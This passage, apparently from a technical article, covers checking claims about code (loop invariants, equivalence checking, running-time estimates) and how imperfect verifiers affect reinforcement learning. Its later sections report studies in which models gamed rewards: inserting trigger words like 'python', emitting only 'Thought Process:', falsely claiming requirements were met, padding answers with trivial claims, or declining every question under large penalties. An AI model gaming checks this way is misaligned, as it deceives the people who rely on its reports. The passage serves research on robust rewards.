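The tool LORIS gives more precise feedback. The model writes its argument in English and translates the main steps into formulas, which a solver checks one by one. In this example, the solver rejected the step from "the counter is greater than m" to "the counter is m + 1", and the model used that feedback to add the missing limit.

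Li and colleagues tested LORIS on 460 C programs, each with a single loop. With GPT-4.1, it solved 445 in at least one of five attempts. A successful attempt took 56 seconds and cost about 4 cents on average. The verifier was limited to five seconds per condition. The model's first proposal sufficed in only 59 percent of the successful attempts, and the rest depended on feedback. These programs are small, and larger ones with several nested loops need several invariants that fit together.

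A good invariant can be very short. In an example from *Quokka* (2025), the task is to show that `x` is never 700, and the invariant is that dividing `x` by 7 always leaves a remainder of 3. This rules out 700, which is divisible by 7, so the verifier needs only two queries. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on the bounded model checker of that name, describes how invariants proposed by a language model can reduce the need to unroll loops. The tool may then be able to confirm a claim for every run instead of only up to a bound.

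### Why finding the strongest claim is harder

In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018) proved a general result about the difference between checking claims and finding them. They compared two kinds of tools. A *verifier* receives a program and a claim about it, and answers "true" or "don't know". An *analyzer* receives only the program and has to choose a true claim about it from a given set, the more specific the better.

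Anyone with an analyzer can build an equally powerful verifier. If the analyzer finds that a result is between 0 and 50, the verifier can confirm that it never exceeds 100. Anyone with a verifier can also build an equally powerful analyzer by trying every possible claim and keeping the strongest one the verifier confirms. This works if the set of possible claims is finite and the verifier meets a few reasonable conditions, such as confirming "A and B" whenever it confirms A and B separately.

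If the set of possible claims is infinite, no general method can turn a verifier into an equally powerful analyzer. Cousot and colleagues prove this with the claims "stops on input 0 within n steps", one for each whole number n, plus an empty claim that is true of every program. A verifier can check whether a program stops within n steps by running it for n steps. An equally powerful analyzer would have to return the claim with the smallest correct n for a program that stops, and the empty claim for one that doesn't. This would solve the halting problem for input 0, which is impossible.

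Some infinite sets of claims are easy to check. For example, counting the lines in a text gives the strongest true claim of the form "the text has at most n lines". But in the halting example, a search for n would never end if the program didn't stop.

An explanation is easier for a tool to check if it includes a specific number. For example, "The Zune loop takes at most 30 rounds for any date before 2010" is easier to check than "the loop is fast", which would require the tool to find a limit itself.

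### Do two programs do the same thing?

Programmers often claim that a new version of a function does the same thing as the old one. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide this for every pair of programs.

If the code has no loops and uses fixed-size numbers, both the inputs and the steps are finite, so a solver can search for an input on which the original and rewritten versions differ. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee et al., 2021) does this for LLVM's rewrites. It can confirm, for example, that `max(x, y) < x` is always false. It allows the new version to behave differently where the old one's behavior was undefined, as in a division by zero.

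LLVM's tests compare the rewritten code with text a developer wrote in advance, so a wrong rewrite passes if the developer expected it. Alive2 instead compares what the code does before and after the rewrite. Running it on LLVM's tests took about 2.5 hours on an eight-core computer and led the researchers to report 47 new bugs.

Alive2 checks loops only up to a limited number of iterations. In a test on 36 bugs that other people had reported, it missed seven. One would have required about 65,000 iterations, another involved an infinite loop, and the other five were missed because of a simplification in how the tool handles memory. During a compilation of SQLite, Alive2 examined about 12,200 pairs of functions. It confirmed 2,314, found 38 violations and ran out of time on 2,102. Another 7,543 used features it didn't yet support.

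Even code without loops can take a long time to check. Dividing `x` by `y`, rounding down and multiplying by `y` again never gives more than `x`. For 32-bit numbers, Alive2 had not confirmed this after two hours. Its solver translates the division into a large circuit of single bits, in which the arithmetic that makes the claim obvious is hard to recognize. Trivet can use that arithmetic in a proof, and it confirmed the claim in 339 seconds.

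Trivet settled 147 of its 148 cases. In the remaining case, LLVM replaces a loop that adds `x` to a sum n times with the product x × n. This is correct arithmetic, but LLVM uses a special value called *poison* to mark the result of certain invalid operations. If `x` is poison and n is 0, the loop never uses `x` and returns 0, but the product is poison. GPT-5.5 didn't find this counterexample in five attempts.

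### Models as judges of equivalence

Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent is quick, but its answer comes without a proof. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs. Half of the pairs were equivalent, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. The best model, o3-mini, scored 78.0 percent. The top scores in the two hardest categories were 62.3 and 68.8 percent.

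A newer study suggests that such verdicts are least reliable on difficult problems. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, used programs that people had written for programming contests. On pairs in the same language, o4-mini's answers changed as the problems became harder:

| Pairs that o4-mini called equivalent | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
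|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs | 83.0% | 54.2% |
| Non-equivalent pairs | 5.5% | 33.3% |

If half the pairs are equivalent, a verdict of "equivalent" is right about 94 percent of the time on the easiest problems, but only 62 percent on the hardest.

The model also judged 900 pairs of programs three times each, and its answer changed on 18 percent of them. On 81 pairs, at least two of its three answers disagreed with the benchmark's labels. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash both failed on 24 of these as well. But the labels can be wrong, because Sun and colleagues labeled two programs equivalent if both passed the contest's tests, which can miss differences. When they examined 72 of the 81 pairs by hand, they attributed 17 of the disagreements to problems with the labels.

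According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026), chip designers use learned models to predict whether two designs are equivalent, but mainly as a filter. They make the final decision with a formal tool that returns a proof or a counterexample. Even a formal proof may cover only a limited number of clock cycles. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for generated circuits, limits its proofs to 30 cycles, so it may miss bugs that appear later.

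### How does the running time grow?

Equivalent programs can differ greatly in speed. Programmers usually describe a program's speed by how its running time grows with the size of the input, as in "the time grows with the square of the list's length". This function checks whether a list contains a duplicate:

```python
def has_duplicate(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        for j in range(i):
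            if xs[i] == xs[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

If all n elements are different, the program makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 499,500 for 1,000 elements and 1,999,000 for 2,000. If the running time is proportional to n^k, doubling n multiplies it by 2^k. Here the number of comparisons grows about fourfold, so k is about 2.

Suppose a tester measures the function on lists of random digits from 0 to 9. Any 11 digits contain a duplicate, so the function stops after at most 55 comparisons, even if the list has a million elements. The growth curve is flat, so the tester might conclude that running time doesn't depend on length. The measurements are correct, but they don't include the worst case.

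*Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026) describes a similar problem with algorithms for networks of V points and E links. A good algorithm's running time may grow with E × log V, and a slower one's with V². If most points are linked to each other, E is close to V², so the two curves look almost the same. The difference becomes clear only in networks with few links.

Measurements can't strictly refute a claim about growth, because such a claim allows any running time on inputs below some unstated size. A claim with specific numbers is easier to refute. One run on 1,000 different elements disproves the claim that `has_duplicate` makes at most 10n comparisons, because it makes 499,500 comparisons and the limit is 10,000.

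Growth curves are still useful for estimating how a program's running time and memory use increase with input size. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that runs a Python function on increasingly large inputs and finds the type of curve that best fits the measurements. In samples of 125 programs each, its results matched human labels 84 percent of the time for running time and 82 percent for memory. The researchers describe the result as an estimate, not a proof.

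They used these estimates to test how well 14 language models could predict the growth of running time from the code. The best scored 41.4 percent. The labels contain errors, so some predictions counted as wrong may have been right. Another system, *ShadowProbe* (2026), has a language model write programs that generate inputs of a chosen size, then classifies the growth from measured running times. The result doesn't depend on the model's own prediction of the running time, but a poor choice of inputs can still distort it.

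One can prove a limit on running time by adding a counter to the program and finding an invariant for it. If `c` counts the rounds of the loop in `total`, the invariant is c = i and i ≤ n, so the loop runs exactly n times. *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey, mentions an analysis that finds limits on resource use and generates certificates for the proof assistant Rocq, which serve as witnesses for those limits. *CrossCheck I* (2026) also presents a verified checker for certificates of this kind.

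### Replacing an expensive claim with a cheap one

Without a proof, it's often possible to check a weaker claim instead. "This function sorts any list" covers infinitely many lists. "This function sorts every list of up to six elements with values 0, 1 and 2" covers only

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093 lists,

which a computer can try in a fraction of a second.

The weaker claim follows from the original, so a single failure refutes both. But if all 1,093 tests pass, they confirm only the weaker one. For example, a function could move every copy of the smallest element to the front and every copy of the largest to the back, and leave the rest in their original order. It would pass all the tests, because the test lists contain only three values, so the elements in the middle are all equal. But it would return [1, 3, 2, 4] unchanged.

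Using six values instead of three raises the number of lists to 55,987, but testing them all still takes little compute. If the function uses the elements only by comparing them with each other, these tests cover every list of up to six elements, whatever the values. They don't cover longer lists. Java's TimSort doesn't merge runs in arrays of fewer than 32 elements, so none of these tests would reach the code that crashed.

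Other expensive claims have cheaper versions too:

| Expensive claim | Cheaper version | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| "It never crashes" | It doesn't crash if each loop runs at most 5 times | Longer runs |
| "It is thread-safe" | On this input, no run with at most four thread switches violates an assertion | Other inputs, and bugs that need more switches |
| "The two versions are equivalent" | They agree on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers | Differences that need larger numbers |
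| "It runs in linear time" | It makes at most 10n comparisons on these 100 lists | All other lists |

An invariant is usually a stronger claim than the original, because it describes every round of the loop and not just the result. This makes it easier to check, and if it holds, the original claim follows. Checking a weaker claim is useful for finding errors with little work, but confirming the original requires checking a claim at least as strong. If only the weaker claim has passed, an explanation should state its limits, as Viverra's comments state their bounds.

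## How much checking error a reward signal can tolerate

Almost every checker described so far makes mistakes, and a model trained on its verdicts learns from those mistakes. Training can tolerate many random errors. A checker that makes the same mistake every time can do much more harm, because the model may learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts.

### How errors weaken the signal

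Let a be a verifier's rate of false acceptances among wrong answers, and r its rate of false rejections among right ones. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a wrong answer earns a on average, and a right answer earns 1 − r. If truth is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − r) × truth.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* by treating the verifier as a noisy channel that flips some of the rewards.

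Training compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, so the constant a cancels out. This leaves the factor 1 − a − r, which is Youden's index, J. With a = 0.2 and r = 0.1, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong answers 0.2, a difference of 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier.

A checker's J depends on which wrong answers the model writes, so it isn't fixed. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose false-acceptance rate rose from 32 to 83 percent as the model writing the answers got stronger.

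### Learning, drifting and unlearning

*Rate or Fate?* analyzes what J does to training over many steps. In the simplest version, the model gives a wrong answer to a task with probability p, and each training step changes p by about

−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)².

Here η is the step size and σ is the spread of the rewards, which the standard method divides by. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. If J is positive, p falls toward 0 and the model learns. If J is 0, p drifts without direction. If J is negative, wrong answers get more reward than right ones and p rises toward 1.

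According to this formula, the size of a positive J affects how fast the model learns but not where learning ends. At J = 0.5, training would take roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. The change is also zero when p is 1, because the model then never writes a right answer for the verifier to reward.

The result assumes that the verifier's errors are random and independent, and that training takes small steps with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers often add such a penalty to keep training stable. With the penalty, training settles at an error rate between the two extremes, so extra steps may never compensate for the noise.

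The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python tasks. They ran each program's tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8 percent of separate validation tasks before training. These are its averages over five runs of 1,410 steps:

| J | False acceptances (a) | False rejections (r) | Tasks solved after training |
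|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change is as predicted. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up.

With J = 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. A possible reason is that the formula divides by σ, the spread of the rewards. Early in training, most answers are wrong, so a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer gives few rewards. This makes σ small and each step larger. At the starting accuracy, J / σ is about 1.6 with only false rejections and 0.7 with only false acceptances. Late in training, when most answers are right, J / σ is larger with only false acceptances.

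### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, it's possible to correct for them. Cai and colleagues propose two methods. The *backward correction* replaces each reward with

(reward − a) / (1 − a − r).

If a verifier accepts 10 percent of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20 percent of right ones (r = 0.2), an accepted answer scores 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a rejected one scores −0.1 / 0.7 ≈ −0.14. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 and wrong answers average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0, the same averages a perfect verifier would give.

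Dividing by a small J, however, magnifies the effect of random errors in the verdicts. At J = 0.1, the scores of accepted and rejected answers are 10 points apart, so a few chance errors can dominate a training step. The method also requires both error rates, and one of them, a, is often hard to measure.

The *forward correction* requires only r. It gives accepted answers a weight of r and rejected answers a weight of r − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for wrong ones. On average, training therefore discourages wrong answers and neither encourages nor discourages right ones. To estimate r, the researchers have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

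Developers have to apply either correction after the comparison within each group, which would otherwise undo the backward correction completely.

On six mathematics benchmarks, the forward correction raised the average accuracy of four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points over an uncorrected rule-based verifier. All four models did worse when the small language model judged every answer than when the rule-based verifier did. With the small model as judge, Llama-3.2-3B fell from its starting accuracy of 12.6 percent to 8.7 percent.

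Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depend on an answer's format. The verifier always gave the same verdict on the same answer. It accepted 20 percent of wrong answers and, depending on the format, rejected either 5 or 45 percent of right ones, so J was positive for every format. Training without a correction still lowered average accuracy from 20.3 to 17.6 percent, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9 percent.

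### Errors that a model can learn to use

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compare random errors with *systematic errors*, which depend on some feature of the task or answer. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The right answers are easy to compute, so the researchers could add a specific error to a perfect verifier and still track the models' true accuracy.

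Random errors and systematic false rejections both delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. At first r was close to 1 and J close to 0, but the models learned to avoid the error. One began answering in Chinese, while the other kept answering in English but inserted repeated words that confused the language detector.

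Systematic false acceptances were worse. One verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to start with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic. But once nearly every answer earned the reward, the model had little left to learn from, and its accuracy leveled off at 64.3 percent, according to Gupta and Joshi.

Another verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code and then make up the code's output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a perfect verifier.

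J doesn't predict this collapse. The "python" verifier never rejected a right answer, so r was 0 and J could not fall below 0, which by the formula should have meant drift at worst. But J compares all right answers with all wrong ones, so it misses the difference between answers with "python" and answers without it. Any answer with "python" earns 1, while other answers earn 1 only if they are right. A model that gets a fifth of the sums right therefore gains far more by adding "python" than by improving its arithmetic.

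Whether such an error leads to a plateau or a collapse depends on the behavior that comes with the trigger. Egashira and colleagues measured how much more often answers with the trigger are truly correct than answers on average, and called this the trigger's *conditional advantage*. Among the many three-token phrases they tried as triggers, those that were common at the start caused a collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and usually a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before doing harm.

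A verifier with a lower error rate at the start of training can lead to worse models. When one verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side, the models' accuracy leveled off. When it accepted such answers on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models did worse, probably because it rewarded them for consistently guessing too high or too low.

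Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model still produced the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning.

### An experiment with real tests

Egashira and colleagues designed their errors by hand, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines errors that occur naturally in MBPP's tests for short Python tasks. The experiment was preregistered, meaning the researcher fixed the main questions and the analysis before collecting the data.

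The researcher trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks in two groups of runs, which differed only in the tests a program had to pass to earn reward. One group of five runs used MBPP's original tests, about 3 per task. The other used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. All runs lasted 400 steps.

The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training and scored 0.20 points lower on tasks outside the training set. The 95 percent upper limit on that deficit was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5 points, so the weak tests inflated the training reward but did little measurable harm.

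The loss could still be meaningful. Training improved the models by only about 2 points on these tasks, so a loss at the upper limit of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain.

A program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones isn't always wrong, because the extra tests have faults too. The researcher examined all 2,821 such programs that had earned reward and found that 47.6 percent were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 61 percent. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits, or because they followed a different convention from the tests. The share of wrong programs was 45 percent for a second model and 63 percent for a third.

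Rewarding so many wrong programs did little damage partly because training doesn't favor either a right or a wrong program when both pass in the same group. All the passing programs failed the extra tests in only about 12 percent of the groups that had a passing program. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and these programs' share of the reward didn't grow, even when training continued to 800 steps. The researcher also found no sign of a general trick, like the word "python", that would work on many tasks.

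The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models or longer training might find such tricks. The study also offers a way to predict on which tasks training will reward wrong programs. Before training, the researcher had the model write 16 programs per task and checked whether any passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On tasks where at least one did, 45.9 percent of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on other tasks.

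### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Some studies conclude that imperfect verifiers are good enough, while others call noisy data destructive. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and attribute most of this disagreement to the kind of error each study examined.

One study found noise mostly harmless. The researchers flipped the rewards on a random 40 percent of questions, so J was 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. Another study found noise destructive. Its wrong reference answers were the model's own typical mistakes, and scores fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. A forward correction using the true error rates didn't help.

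Language models used as judges can make errors of the "python" kind even when no one has deliberately introduced them. In one study, a judge accepted answers that only began as if reasoning would follow. After training, 94 percent of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

| Kind of error | Example | Typical effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Flipped verdicts | Slower learning, sometimes lower final accuracy |
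| Systematic false rejection | Right answers in an unexpected format | Delay, or a plateau if it affects a whole subject |
| False acceptance without a general trick | MBPP's weak tests | Higher reward with little change in ability |
| Wrong reference answers that match the model's own mistakes | Answer keys written by the model | Lower accuracy, depending on the error rate |
| False acceptance that the model can learn to trigger | "python" | Plateau or collapse |

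Some results don't fit this scheme. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped 30 percent of rewards, although J was 0.4. Random rewards, for which J is 0, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the same mathematics benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but the model may have seen the benchmark's problems before. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

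### Ten claims in one explanation

None of these studies rewarded a model for explaining code, but the formula for J can be extended to that case. The figures below come from a calculation, not an experiment.

Suppose an explanation contains ten claims and earns reward only if the checker accepts all of them. For each claim, let the false-rejection rate be 2 percent and the false-acceptance rate 20 percent, and suppose the errors are independent. An explanation whose claims are all true passes with probability

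0.98^10 ≈ 82 percent.

If exactly one claim is false, the probability is

0.98^9 × 0.20 ≈ 17 percent.

For telling these two explanations apart, J is therefore about 0.82 − 0.17 = 0.65. For a single claim it is 0.78. In general, for n claims,

J = (1 − r)^(n − 1) × (1 − a − r).

| Claims | All true: passes | One false: passes | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 20% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 82% | 17% | 0.65 |
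| 20 | 67% | 14% | 0.53 |
| 50 | 36% | 7% | 0.29 |

False rejections matter more as explanations get longer, because each added true claim can be wrongly rejected. With ten claims, raising r from 2 to 10 percent lowers J from 0.65 to 0.27, while raising a by the same 8 points lowers it only to 0.58. This kind of reward also favors short explanations, since each extra claim, even a true one, lowers the chance of passing.

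Rewarding the share of accepted claims removes this penalty but weakens the signal. One false claim in ten then lowers the expected reward by only a tenth of 0.78, or 0.078. If the model adds 30 obvious claims, such as "the function has a name", the loss shrinks to about 0.02.

An average false acceptance rate of 20 percent can also hide a systematic error. Suppose a fifth of all false claims concern running time, and the checker accepts all of these but rejects every other false claim. The average is 20 percent, but for claims about running time, a is 1 and J is 1 − 1 − 0.02 = −0.02. False claims about running time therefore receive slightly more reward than true ones, so training does not favor true claims about it.

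### Claims that the checker can't settle

A checker will often answer "unknown", and that answer needs a reward score. If "unknown" counts as a pass, every claim the checker can't settle passes, whether it is true or false. For these claims, a is 1, r is 0 and J is 0. If "unknown" counts as a failure, a is 0 and r is 1, so J is again 0. No score for "unknown" can show the model which of these claims are true, because they all get the same score.

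The choice still affects which claims the model learns to make:

| Score for "unknown" | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Same as for an accepted claim | The model prefers claims nobody can check, such as "the code is efficient" |
| Same as for a rejected claim | The model leaves out true claims that are hard to prove, such as "it is thread-safe" |
| Left out of the score | Vague claims cost nothing, and the model may avoid checkable claims it could get wrong |
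| Something in between | The effect depends on how often the model's checkable claims pass |

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides evidence about the first and last of these. Small models were shown a Python function that was either correct or had one planted bug. A model could answer "correct" and earn a fixed reward b without any check. It could also answer "buggy" and give an input meant to expose the bug, which earned a reward w only if the input worked.

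Answering "correct" on a buggy program is wrong but always earns a reward of b. Answering "buggy" earns a reward of w if the model's input works, so if inputs work with probability s, it earns s × w on average. Training should favor finding bugs only if s × w is greater than b. One model's inputs worked 73.5 percent of the time before training, so w would have to be more than about 1.36 times b.

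The researchers trained two models with different rewards:

| s × w / b | Buggy programs | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | The models flagged at most 3% by the end | |
| 1.25 | Detection first fell to nearly zero and was still recovering when training ended | |
| 2 | Detection survived | The models called 79% and 78% correct, compared with 80% and 74% before training |
| 3 | The models flagged 93% and 87% | The models called only 45% and 52% correct |

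The models learned to approve everything when the reward for bugs was too small and to report bugs that didn't exist when it was too large. Each row describes only one run per model, so the exact limits are uncertain.

The models that approved everything may still have been able to tell the difference. In a similar experiment with logic puzzles, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states before reinforcement learning. The classifier's scores still separated the two kinds of puzzle after the model had stopped giving the honest answer.

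### When the model itself answers "unknown"

A reward can also allow the model to say that it doesn't know. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on school mathematics, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. The model was right 70 percent of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, always answering earns more on average than never answering if the deduction is below 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3 points.

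The results imply that the model kept answering when the deduction for a wrong answer was about 3 points. When it was about 9 points, the model ended up answering at most 3 percent of the questions, although it could have earned points on the ones it was almost sure to get right. SV-COMP's penalties are 16 times the reward for a right verdict, and training with penalties that large might teach a similar model to answer "unknown" to everything.

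*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in models retrained with five published methods for reducing factual errors. One method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model's chance of being right is above two thirds. Some of the training runs ended with the model refusing to answer, but adding a preparatory training stage and changing the learning rate prevented this.

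### Do such rewards produce vague or trivial claims?

FactGRPO, another method in the same study, can reward an answer for adding trivial claims. It extracts the claims from a long answer and looks for supporting evidence. If S of T claims have support, the main part of the reward is S / (1 + T). With 5 supported claims out of 10, this is 5/11, or 0.45. Adding ten obvious true claims, all with support, raises it to 15/21, or 0.71, without correcting any of the unsupported claims.

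Amatya and colleagues found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and that 36 percent of the trained model's biographies contained some. But such claims were about as common in the long answers of models trained with other methods. A model can therefore game the reward by adding irrelevant claims, but the experiment, which used only a tenth of the original amount of training, doesn't show that the model learned to do so.

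The evidence for very short answers is clearer. The FAITH method rewards agreement with short reference answers, and the model trained with it gave one-word answers even when asked for a biography. Its biographies contained 0.6 checkable claims on average, compared with 27.6 before training. On a set of general questions, its average accuracy per answer was 10 percent if answers without claims counted as zero and 78 percent if they were left out, so leaving them out would make a model that says almost nothing look reliable.

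FactGRPO treats a claim without supporting evidence as false, even if it is true. Two of the researchers reviewed a similar checker's verdicts. Among the claims on which they agreed, the checker was correct on 97 percent of those it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. Training a model on such verdicts favors well-documented facts over true statements that are harder to look up.

One way to discourage vague and missing claims is to list in advance what an explanation must cover, such as whether the function stops, what it returns and how its running time grows. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such checklists reward completeness more than precision, even if the judge applies them correctly. In experiments described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly wrote that it had met the requirements when the requested explanation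 was missing, and the judge could still give these answers high scores.

The researchers then regraded the answers, telling the judge to ignore such claims and to quote the text that met each content requirement. Most of the drop in scores came from this second grading. A quote shows only that an explanation addresses a point, so a false statement about the code could still pass. To earn reward for a claim about the code's behavior, a model would also need to supply something a machine can check, such as an input, a loop invariant or a limit on the number of steps.
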